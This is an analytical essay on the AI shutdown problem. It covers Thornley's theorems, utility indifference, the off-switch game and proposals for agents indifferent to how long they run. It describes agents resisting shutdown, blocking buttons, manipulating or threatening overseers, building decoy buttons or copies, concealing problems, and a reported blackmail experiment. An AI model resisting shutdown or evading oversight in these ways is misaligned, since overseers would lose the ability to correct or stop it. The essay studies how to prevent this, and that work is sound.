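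The third theorem replaces the numbers with letters and applies to any agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity, with any set of values for which it satisfies Patience. Let Stop be ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, shutdown⟩, which matches Original until someone presses the button at the later step. The agent prefers Wait to Stop, or it prefers Stop to Rush. Only Completeness excludes a fourth case, in which the agent has a preferential gap between carrying on and shutting down.

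The theorem also shows that a more patient agent will sacrifice more now for the same later gain. It demands less later for each unit it gives up now, so *k* and *l* can be smaller, and *e* can be larger if the later gain *ke* stays the same. For a gain of 6 units at the second step, the agent with a factor of 0.8 would give up anything less than 4.8 units at the first. With a factor of 0.5 it would give up anything less than 3, and a perfectly patient agent would give up anything less than 6.

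### Giving up 50 facts to avoid shutdown

Thornley applies the argument to the fact-finding agent, counting each fact as one unit of utility. He supposes that a reasonably useful agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, both of which end with shutdown at the third step.

He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more step without finding anything. The agent is therefore indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up all 50 facts at the first step so that it could find 101 facts at the second step instead of shutting down.

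The more patient the agent is, the more facts it would give up. For example, it might value each fact found at the second step at a fixed fraction of one found at the first, and value shutdown the same as finding nothing.

| Weight of a fact at the second step | Most facts it would give up at the first step to find 101 at the second |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 |

Developers face a trade-off between patience and shutdownability. They could avoid the larger sacrifices by making the agent less patient, but it would then neglect long projects that people want it to carry out.

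The direction of the result depends on the assumption about the idle step, which is not one of the theorem's conditions. Consider an agent that ranks facts the same way but regards each step of running as a burden that takes 200 facts to offset. It still prefers 101 facts later to 50 now when the number of steps is the same. But it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩, because 101 facts are too few to justify another step. This agent would make sacrifices to bring about its own shutdown. The theorem shows that a patient agent has one of two troublesome kinds of preference, but not that it will try to stay on.

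### What interference requires beyond the theorems

In the abstract of his preprint, Thornley wrote that the three theorems "show" that agents satisfying the conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. In the journal abstract, he wrote "suggest" instead. "Suggest" is more accurate, because the second and third theorems establish relations among preferences, and predicting that an agent will use resources to influence the button requires several more assumptions.

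One concerns what the agent gains by carrying on. In the third theorem, it accepts a loss of *e* in return for a future that is also better by *ke*. Suppose the agent that is indifferent between ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ would lose 4 units by blocking the press, with the second step unchanged. Blocking it would then give the agent ⟨6, 10⟩. If it prefers more utility to less, this is worse than ⟨10, 10⟩, and therefore worse than shutting down. The agent would give up 4 units for ⟨6, 16⟩, but it would give up nothing just to prevent this shutdown. The prediction therefore assumes that agents will often be able to reach futures good enough, or need to escape futures bad enough, to justify the loss.

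The agent must also have a way of interfering that is within its means. Thornley infers that if the agent is willing to give up utility, it would spend the time, energy and computing power that would have produced that utility. This is reasonable if the agent values those resources only for what they produce. But it doesn't follow that whatever it is willing to spend would be enough to defeat a well-guarded button. Overseers can make interference require more resources, and the theorem sets no upper limit on how much it would have to require to deter the agent.

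Uncertainty makes interfering with the button even harder to justify. The third theorem's lists describe trajectories that the agent would get for certain, but a real agent may not know whether anyone will press the button or whether its interference will work. Suppose the fact-finding agent maximizes the expected number of facts, without discounting. It can find 50 facts at the first step or spend that step interfering, and it will find 101 at the second step if nobody presses the button. Interfering is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a press by more than 50/101, or about 49.5 percentage points. If the agent thinks the chance of a press is only 30 percent, it should find the 50 facts instead. If it could find 1,010 facts at the second step, a reduction of five percentage points would be enough to justify interfering.

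Thorstad argues that a request to shut down may change what an agent believes and prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it there, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to carry on unless someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could turn out very badly, especially if it is emphatic, so an agent that considers this evidence may conclude that shutting down is better. If the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, it may also value carrying on less when that means defying a request.

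The change in beliefs is compatible with all three theorems, because the lotteries already reflect what the agent believes. But it helps only if the agent cares about whatever worries the people asking it to stop. If they convince the fact-finding agent that its experiments are poisoning a river, it has no reason to stop unless the poison will leave it with fewer facts. Thorstad argues that anyone who uses the theorems to predict a catastrophe must therefore defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He says this is a much stronger claim than Thornley's, which is that it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want. This is a fair objection to the prediction, but it is weaker against Thornley's engineering question, because a designer who wants to be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown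 button needs positive evidence that it cares enough about such requests.

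## Objections to the conditions of the shutdown theorems

A designer can look for such evidence among the theorems' conditions. For each condition, Thornley asks whether people could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. The table omits Completeness, which he left to separate work, and Pareto Indifference, which he does not assess on its own.

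| Condition | Could a useful agent violate it? | Would that keep the agent shutdownable? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | Hard to see how, since the agent wouldn't think even one step ahead | – |
| Better Chances | Doubtful, since sensible action under uncertainty seems to need it | – |
| Transitivity | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
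| Option Set Independence | Perhaps, with a correction to its utility function | Some promise, but known failures |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Yes, if it learns an aversion to manipulation | At most part of a solution |
| Patience | Only by becoming less useful | Only if interfering always costs more than the agent would pay |

Thornley adds in a footnote that our confidence that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone should not exceed our confidence that it violates at least one condition. This is slightly too strong, because an agent could meet every condition and still have no reason to interfere, like the agent that has already found every fact within its reach. But designers can't assume that their agents will have nothing left to do.

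His doubts about the less promising conditions, such as Transitivity, seem right. An agent that ignores any difference of less than 1 unit of utility violates Transitivity (and Better Chances too), because it is indifferent between 10 and 9.4, and between 9.4 and 8.8, but prefers 10 to 8.8. This violation keeps the warehouse robot from interfering with the button only when the robot has little at stake. If it valued carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 9.99, it would gain only 0.004 by blocking the door and would have no preference for doing so. If it valued shutting down at 0, it would gain 4 and block the door as before.

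### Armstrong's correction

The proposal that violates Option Set Independence is older than the shutdown problem. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the guard, the detonator or the explosives before defecting. But if it didn't care whether the explosives went off, this step would only make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail. It would probably defect without taking it, and the guard could then destroy the AI.

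Armstrong's method doesn't require the designers to know how much the AI values defecting. They would need to know this to give the explosion the same utility as a successful defection directly, and if they knew it, they could simply remove the value. For each history leading up to the moment when the explosives may go off, let U₁ be the utility the AI expects if they do and U₀ the utility it expects if they don't. For every outcome in which they go off, Armstrong replaces the utility u with u − U₁ + U₀. The average over those outcomes is then U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, so the AI expects the same utility either way.

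Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 without an explosion. If there is an explosion, its half-finished project is equally likely to survive (worth 3) or perish (worth 1), so U₁ is 2. The correction adds 8 to both outcomes, making them 11 and 9, with an average of 10. If a better project worth 15 became available, the correction would rise to 13 and the average to 15. The agent would then prefer an explosion to continuing the old project, though it was previously indifferent between them. This violation of Option Set Independence makes the tie robust, because the correction restores a tie that the slightest improvement to one side would ordinarily break.

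The formula also shows why Soares and colleagues' agent won't accept even a slight delay to make the machinery on a building site stop on command. Any improvement it made to the outcome after the button is pressed would raise U₁, and the correction would subtract that gain.

Their other example, in which the agent builds an arm to press its own button if a coin lands tails, violates the assumption in Armstrong's proof that the event is independent of everything before it. Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. A person's decision to press a button usually depends on how things are going, and the agent can influence it. In the example, once the coin has landed tails, the button is certain to be pressed, so calculating U₀ by Armstrong's original definition would mean dividing zero by zero. He had warned that this might happen if an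 agent learned the event's result in advance.

Armstrong also worried about an AI that could rewrite its own utility function. He saw no obvious reason for the AI to drop the correction, but thought it might, for example, raise the value of defecting in situations the correction didn't cover. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a stricter goal, an agent that wants to preserve the switch and its effects even when it can modify itself.

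### A trained aversion to manipulation

The more natural idea is to train an agent to dislike interfering with its button. Such an agent would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and also Pareto Indifference in the third theorem, because it would care whether it had blocked a door even if its utilities and the time of shutdown were the same.

Thornley imagines developers training an agent in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button, and giving it less reward when it does. The agent eventually lets the person through reliably, but it may have learned an aversion either to manipulation in general or only to blocking people's way. A powerful agent could also hide behavior that it expects people to dislike, give misleading arguments against pressing the button, make threats, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. The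 developers could train against each of these, but this might only give the agent a longer list of specific aversions. There seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, so the agent could easily learn the list instead of the concept. The third theorem makes this more worrying, since it suggests that a patient agent would often give up a good deal to find a form of manipulation that isn't on the list.

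The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose an agent treats manipulation as a loss of 100 units and can never gain more than 20 from it during training. It doesn't manipulate anyone in training, but after deployment it finds an opportunity worth 5,000 that it can take only if nobody shuts it down, so it interferes. An aversion of 10,000 units would have produced the same behavior in training.

Barrington tries to solve the second problem with absolute duties, which no gain could outweigh, but he still has to specify them without loopholes. Soares and colleagues object to the whole approach. They compare it to fixing a toaster design that would burn the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for ways around its restrictions, even if its programmers expect the search to fail.

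Thornley's case is strongest as a claim about what developers can currently verify. His objections rely on the fact that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell a general aversion from a list of specific ones, or to measure how strong an aversion is. Better methods of inspecting trained systems would weaken both.

### Respect for requests

Thorstad thinks many agents would violate the condition without any special training. He adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. An agent might be indifferent between blocking the door and leaving it alone if nobody has made a request. But blocking the door after a request means defying someone, and an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to that, so the first theorem does not apply to it.

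This avoids the theorem in the same way as a trained aversion, but it partly answers the worry that the aversion would be too narrow. An agent that cares about people's wishes has the same reason not to build a decoy button as not to block a door. Thorstad adds that developers would need to train a specific aversion to manipulation only if their agents were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. But Thornley needs to assume only that developers can't yet rule out that disposition. An agent that has obeyed every request so far may care about people's wishes, or it may have learned to obey only the kinds of request used in training.

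The argument also covers only what an agent does after someone asks it to shut down, and an agent that would obey may still prefer not to be asked. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if no request comes. If one does come, it values obeying at 6 and defying at 4, so it would obey. With a 50 percent chance of a request, it expects 8 units. If it can cut that chance to 10 percent by keeping quiet about a problem, it expects 9.6, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem forbids agents to prevent requests, but an agent can respect requests already made and still prevent new ones. It would also have to care about what people would ask for if they knew what it knows.

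### Requests as evidence

Thorstad's point that a request is evidence of danger leaves Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation in place. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 units to the agent but −1,000 if it ends in disaster, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent first puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, which makes carrying on worth 8.99. An urgent request raises the chance to 2 percent, and carrying on is now worth −10.2. With the same three probabilities of a press as in the warehouse example, its options look like this:

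| Action | Probability of a press | Expected utility before the request | Expected utility after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 8.09 | −9.18 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 4.50 | −5.10 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.02 |

After the request, the agent stops blocking the door and tries to get someone to press the button, which moves it from the first clause of the theorem to the second. Thorstad describes such agents as shutdown-seeking, which is Thornley's own term, so the example agrees with the theorem. But it undermines the inference that agents will resist shutdown when it matters. The agent starts seeking shutdown once the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 percent, though an agent that valued a disaster at 0 would never do so.

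A second possibility is that the button press itself provides the information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

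Rob would rather go ahead than have Alice stop it, yet it lets her decide. This is consistent with the first theorem because Rob isn't in a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent's action can change the probability of a press but not what is likely to happen afterwards. The booking is worth 10 on average if Rob goes ahead without asking, and 30 if it goes ahead with Alice's approval. If Rob silenced her, it would lose the information in her answer. Information can therefore protect the button in two ways. A request that arrives early can reverse the agent's preference, and an agent that expects a press to be informative is outside the theorem's setting.

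### Why uncertainty does not guarantee deference

The Off-Switch Game supports the more general result that a robot never does better by bypassing a person who approves exactly those actions that are good for them. Bypassing the person is strictly worse if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Russell considers this an important step toward "provably beneficial AI", but Neth argues that the assumptions are too strong for a guarantee.

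He changes the example so that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Rob is now 90 percent sure that she will like it. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but the advantage is tiny. Now let there be a small probability ε that Alice's answer doesn't reflect her true preference. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. The value of letting her decide becomes

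0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2 percent. Beyond that point Rob books without asking. Neth notes that the same thing happens for any positive ε if Rob is confident enough to start with.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalization. Rob meets these conditions, so it would be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could still choose what to do. With ε at 2 percent, a refusal would leave Rob about 16 percent confident that Alice wanted the hotel. Because Rob expects her to gain much more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, booking would still be worth about 2.8, and Rob would ignore her refusal. Good's theorem doesn't cover deferring to Alice, because that requires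 Rob to give up the choice as well as listen.

Neth also doubts that real agents would meet Good's conditions. Decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that replace precise probabilities with ranges, can require an agent to refuse free information. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general. An agent that suspects it may update wrongly can also be right to refuse free information, and a sophisticated agent would presumably know that its reasoning can fail.

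Neth's most damaging objection concerns Rob's prior, the probabilities the AI starts with. The off-switch game was attractive because designers didn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since an AI that was uncertain about them would let people correct it. But if people's answers can mislead Rob, whether it defers to them depends on its prior, and a prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to get right as a reward function. Neth applies this to an example from Russell, in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would approve, it goes ahead without asking.

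Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection before the game existed. They described an agent whose task is to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whatever produces it. The agent is uncertain only about what its designers told it to be uncertain about, so it would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

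Other work on the off-switch game supports the same conclusion. The game's inventors acknowledged that the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone when the person is imperfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) models a person and an AI that each know things the other doesn't. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the AI defer less.

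Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI will be safe. Stronger assumptions about agents yield more interesting guarantees but are less likely to be true of the agents people build. Thornley's program faces this dilemma too, since he wants to prove that agents with certain preferences will be shutdownable. The dilemma is less of a problem for his negative theorems, because a warning about a wide class of agents is useful even if some real agents fall outside it.

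### Impatient agents

One response suggested by the third theorem is to make agents impatient, though this would make them somewhat less useful. Developers could do this with a time-discounted reward function, which would, for example, give less reward for facts the agent discovers later. Thornley calls the idea promising but asks whether people can ensure that interference always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

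Discounting can make an agent useless for long research without stopping it from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent halves the value of a fact for every step it has to wait. A project that yields 1,000 facts in ten steps is worth 1,000/1,024 of a fact to it now, so it would abandon the project to get a single fact immediately. But if it expects to find 10 facts at the next step, it would still give up almost 5 now to prevent a shutdown before then. If the agent loses nothing by interfering, as in the first theorem, it will interfere for the sake of the next step even if it is extremely impatient.

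### Agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson relax the requirement that an agent must not try to cause its button to be pressed, rather than attacking a condition. They accept the theorem's second clause and try to use it. If an agent wants to shut down and can reach its own off-button, it will press it. The desire to shut down also works as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities, since an AI that discovers how to escape human control will use the discovery to shut itself down rather than to harm anyone.

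To get work out of such an agent, its operators would presumably have to keep the button from it until it had finished a task. The old objection then applies, because the agent might find it easier to frighten people into pressing the button than to do the work. The tripwire supports Goldstein and Robinson's more relaxed view of this problem for very capable agents, which could reach the button without help. The danger is greatest with agents of middling ability, which can alarm their operators but can't reach the button themselves. How much harm these agents could do depends on how well the operators match the difficulty of reaching the button to their abilities.

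### Shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake

Thorstad distinguishes the general shutdown problem from what he calls the catastrophic one. To solve the catastrophic problem, an agent only has to comply with shutdown requests, and not prevent them, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, while otherwise pursuing its goals competently. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish its math problems fails to solve the general problem, but that is little evidence that it would fail to solve the catastrophic one. People who argue that AI threatens human survival need the catastrophic problem to be hard, and Thorstad thinks the theorems don't show that it is.

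He makes a parallel point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI systems will seize power at humanity's expense, we would need to show both that power would be useful to them and that they would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment. Likewise, an agent that would rather stay on won't necessarily do so regardless of the harm to people.

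Thornley's paper is about how to design agents and doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so he could accept much of this. But its discussion of trained aversions suggests a reply. An aversion is most likely to fail when an agent discovers an opportunity far larger than any it met in training, and some catastrophes would begin with such an opportunity. Developers also can't let an agent cause real catastrophes to teach it not to. They have to rely on lessons from harmless cases or simulations carrying over to real catastrophes, and they can't yet check whether those lessons will.

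But the catastrophic case is also easier in some ways. As Thorstad points out, an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals an agent might have, and people would presumably make their request as urgently as they could. Which consideration matters more depends on how agents weigh human preferences against very large gains. Experiments on current models can't yet settle this. Several models have resisted shutdown, one by blackmailing a fictional supervisor, but carrying on would not have been catastrophic in any of these experiments.

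## Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Completeness is the one condition of the shutdown theorems that Thornley wants designers to violate on purpose, and only in one place. The agent would keep ordinary preferences about what it achieves in a given time, but would have none about how long it runs. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

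- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both. For the fact-finding agent, which can discover from zero to five facts in a short or a long trajectory, the preferences look like this:

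| | Best | | | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trajectory | 5 facts | 4 facts | 3 facts | 2 facts | 1 fact | 0 facts |
| Long trajectory | 5 facts | 4 facts | 3 facts | 2 facts | 1 fact | 0 facts |

The agent prefers each result to everything on its right in the same row, and has no preference between any result in one row and any result in the other. Under the second theorem, an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long trajectories, because improving either trajectory in a tied pair creates a preference. This agent lacks a preference in all 36 pairs, and even improving a result from no facts to five doesn't create a preference between it and any result in the other row.

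These gaps are wider than everyday ones, because a POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. Thornley sees no reason to think gaps have a maximum size.

The condition places almost no limits on the preferences within each row. An agent that cared only about making paperclips could satisfy it. Thornley therefore expects POST to be easier to instil than human values or a general aversion to resisting shutdown, both of which depend on complicated human preferences. He offers it as a third line of defense in case those two fail.

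### From the 2024 essay to the current paper

Thornley posted his essay on incomplete preferences on LessWrong in February 2024, under the name "Incomplete Preferences Proposal". It is now called "POST-Agents Proposal", and Thornley has added a notice that a newer post supersedes it. The essay's core was a principle called Timestep Dominance. Roughly, an agent that follows it never chooses an option that is worse than another for at least one shutdown time and better for none. Thornley proposed that designers build agents with this principle as well as the preference gaps.

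Thornley calls a similar condition Neutrality in the 2025 paper, which he also issued as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. He now derives it from POST and some conditions that he expects competent agents to meet anyway. The paper's main result is a stronger condition, Neutrality+, meant to show that such agents can be useful as well as safe. He keeps that claim in his latest revision, from July 2026.

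### Why the agent would not resist at random

POST seems dangerous because Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing sometimes one option and sometimes the other. If the agent saw resisting shutdown as a long trajectory and allowing it as a short one, it would sometimes resist.

Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces that choice, because no action makes any trajectory length certain or impossible. Resisting shutdown might lead to a 1 percent chance of early shutdown and a 99 percent chance of late shutdown, and allowing it might lead to the reverse. He calls such lotteries "same-length" because they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never raise that probability by conditioning on evidence, and it might bet everything it had that this length would not occur, with nothing to gain. This argument assumes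 an agent with well-behaved probabilities, so it doesn't cover a trained system that overlooked a possibility.

So the agent needs suitable preferences over lotteries as well as trajectories. Thornley wants it to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL), which he derives from POST with three further conditions:

- Negative Dominance, the axiom that conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete, applied here to trajectories as the possible outcomes.
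- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: suppose the agent has a preference between some two lotteries whose possible lengths overlap only partly. Then there is a threshold below certainty such that the agent prefers one prospect to another whenever the first is better with at least that probability and is never worse. A prospect here is a lottery that also specifies which trajectory occurs in which circumstances.

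If two lotteries share no trajectory lengths, POST rules out a preference between any trajectory of one and any trajectory of the other. Negative Dominance then rules out a preference between the lotteries. Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder to handle. Suppose an agent wants to make money and could be in any of three equally likely circumstances.

| Prospect | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
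|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A is better than B in the first two circumstances, and the agent can't compare them in the third. The same holds for B over C, C over D, D over E, E over F and F over A, though the two circumstances differ from pair to pair. If a two-thirds chance of a better trajectory were enough for a preference, the agent would prefer A to B, B to C and so on around to A again, which Acyclicity forbids. Thornley builds longer cycles for thresholds closer to certainty. The agent therefore has no preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

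### Neutrality and its proof

The argument from POSL to Neutrality needs one more condition, which Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Thornley illustrates it with an ice-cream shop that picks your flavor by spinning a wheel. You have no preference between any two flavors on the wheel, and the seller offers to make a flavor of your choice more likely for a dollar. Thornley expects you to refuse, whether or not your preferences are complete.

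In general, suppose lottery X gives X₁, X₂ and so on, each with positive probability, and lottery Y gives Y₁, Y₂ and so on, again each with positive probability. ILPACS requires the agent to prefer X to Y if it

1. lacks a preference between any two of the Xs,
2. weakly prefers each X to the corresponding Y, and
3. strictly prefers at least one X to the corresponding Y.

Neutrality applies the same idea to shutdown. Let X and Y be any two lotteries that meet three conditions:

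1. They give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths.
2. For at least one of those lengths, the agent prefers X to Y given that length.
3. For every one of those lengths, the agent weakly prefers X to Y given that length.

A neutral agent then reliably chooses X over Y.

We can prove that POSL and ILPACS imply this by dividing each lottery by trajectory length, so that X₁ is what X gives if the trajectory has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. The parts of X differ in length, so by POSL the agent has no preference between any two of them. Neutrality's second and third conditions specify how the agent compares each part of X with the corresponding part of Y. ILPACS then implies that the agent prefers X to Y, and an agent that prefers X reliably chooses it.

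In a worked example with invented scores, an agent can leave its button alone or pay 1 point to make early shutdown less likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to pay | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximized its expected score would give up one point to make late shutdown more likely. A neutral agent declines, because it would score 3 instead of 4 if shutdown came early and 8 instead of 9 if it came late. The only benefit is a higher chance of late shutdown, and the agent does not care when shutdown comes.

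The proof depends on ILPACS more than the ice-cream shop example suggests, because a familiar kind of incomplete preference violates it. The accountant described earlier has two utility functions, which rate her job at 10 and 3, the same job at a dollar less at 9 and 2, and clowning at 4 and 8. An even chance of her job or clowning is worth 7 by the first function and 5.5 by the second. If she can raise the chance of accounting to 90 percent, at a cost of a dollar if she becomes an accountant, the new lottery is worth 8.5 and 2.6. It is better by the first function and worse by the second, so she has a gap between the two lotteries and may choose either. ILPACS would require her to refuse the change. An agent with POST that handled risk as she does could also have a gap between paying and declining in the shutdown example, and would then sometimes pay, so the safety argument depends on ILPACS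 as much as on POST.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect the condition to hold. First, it would be strange to let the wheel decide on Monday, when you could simply pick a flavor, but pay to tilt it on Tuesday, when you couldn't. Second, training would discourage such payments. A coffee-fetching agent that bribed the barista to hand over the right-hand cup instead of an identical left-hand one would waste its user's money. But while that user doesn't care which cup arrives, users often will care how long an agent runs, even though developers want the agent not to care. Ordinary training for useful results therefore gives weaker support to ILPACS when the options are trajectories of different lengths.

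Sami Petersen has an unpublished derivation of Neutrality that replaces ILPACS with a dominance rule. The rule compares lotteries within each set of mutually comparable trajectories, which for a POST-agent means comparing them separately for each trajectory length. This derivation is shorter, but its rule is already close to Neutrality.

### When allowing shutdown is certain

Neutrality is about sacrifices in general, so Thornley adds two conditions to apply it to shutdown. The first, Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC), is about the agent's situation. It holds if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that gives positive probability to the same trajectory lengths, and that the agent weakly prefers at every length and strictly prefers at one or more. Under the second, Maximality, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available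 one, and it picks at random among the remaining options.

If ReSIC holds, then for any way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that the agent prefers by Neutrality. Maximality therefore rules out every way of resisting, so the agent never resists.

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown takes some time, energy or computing power, which the agent could almost always use to get more of what it values at some trajectory length. Even a tiny loss of this kind is enough to keep the agent from resisting, whereas in the third shutdown theorem a patient agent might accept a large loss to influence its shutdown.

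This also reverses one of the trade-offs in the second theorem. Among agents with complete preferences, those that distinguish more finely between results have more preferences about shutdown. But finer distinctions make a neutral agent safer, because it is then more likely to count a minute spent blocking a door as a loss.

### Neutrality+ and its proof

Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful. In Thornley's example, an agent can Exploit, which earns its user $1 now and nothing later, or Invest, which earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. Exploit is better if shutdown comes early and Invest if it comes late, but neutrality doesn't favor either.

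Neutrality+ settles such cases. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Stating it exactly requires a separate utility function for each length, which exists if the agent's preferences over lotteries of that length satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. POST allows this, because its gaps lie only between lengths. Write Xᵢ for what lottery X gives at length *i*, and uᵢ(Xᵢ) for its expected utility. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever

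u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

Expected utility theory would multiply each term by the probability of that length under that option. Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out.

Adding the terms makes sense only if the functions share a scale. Thornley fixes it with a device that he takes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and calls the Ramsey Yardstick. Offer the agent two lotteries:

- an even chance of earning $1 in a short trajectory or $0 in a long one;
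- an even chance of earning $0 in a short trajectory or $1 in a long one.

If the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. A preferential gap is not enough, because the agent's lack of preference must be sensitive to improvements. For example, training must make the agent reliably choose the first lottery if its prize rises to $2.

Besides Neutrality, the separate utility functions and the Yardstick, the derivation uses Transitivity and a version of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. That version lets the agent swap one part of a lottery for another it is indifferent to, provided both parts have the same probabilities over lengths. The choice between Invest and Exploit, with dollars as utilities, illustrates the proof.

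1. Invest gives 0 at the short length and 3 at the long one, a total of 3. Exploit gives 1 and 1, a total of 2.
2. Take an even chance of 0 at the short length and 2.5 at the long one. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers Invest to this, because Invest is as good at the short length and better at the long one.
3. Move one unit of utility from the long length to the short one, which gives 1 and 1.5. By the Yardstick, the agent is indifferent to the move.
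4. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers 1 and 1.5 to Exploit's 1 and 1.
5. By Transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

With more than two lengths, the proof moves utility between two lengths at a time, and the condition about swapping parts keeps the agent indifferent at each move. If X has the higher total, its utility can be redistributed this way to match or beat Y at every length.

An agent with Neutrality+ acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down. Thornley compares it to a person who believes that nothing they do will change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save and plan, but wouldn't waste effort on staying alive. The agent doesn't need a false belief to act this way, since it may know exactly how to influence its shutdown and not care.

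If every real choice is between same-length lotteries, as Thornley argued, Neutrality+ ranks all the options the agent will ever face in deployment, so its preferences there have no gaps. This makes trammelling and similar worries about agents completing their preferences less pressing. Gaps between trajectories of different lengths still matter because training instils them, and they then lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of those lengths.

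### Resistance that costs nothing

ReSIC fails in the setting of the first theorem, where the warehouse robot can block the door without giving anything up. A neutral robot has no reason to block the door or to leave it alone, so Maximality permits both. Thornley replies that interference almost always requires giving something up.

Thornley takes accidental interference more seriously. A neutral paperclip-maker might build a factory where production is easiest, and that spot might be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent is already putting every resource into paperclips, so keeping the button clear would mean making fewer paperclips. Thornley points out that the agent would leave the button alone if it were somewhere else. He recommends several independent shutdown mechanisms, so that the agent is very unlikely to obstruct all of them by chance.

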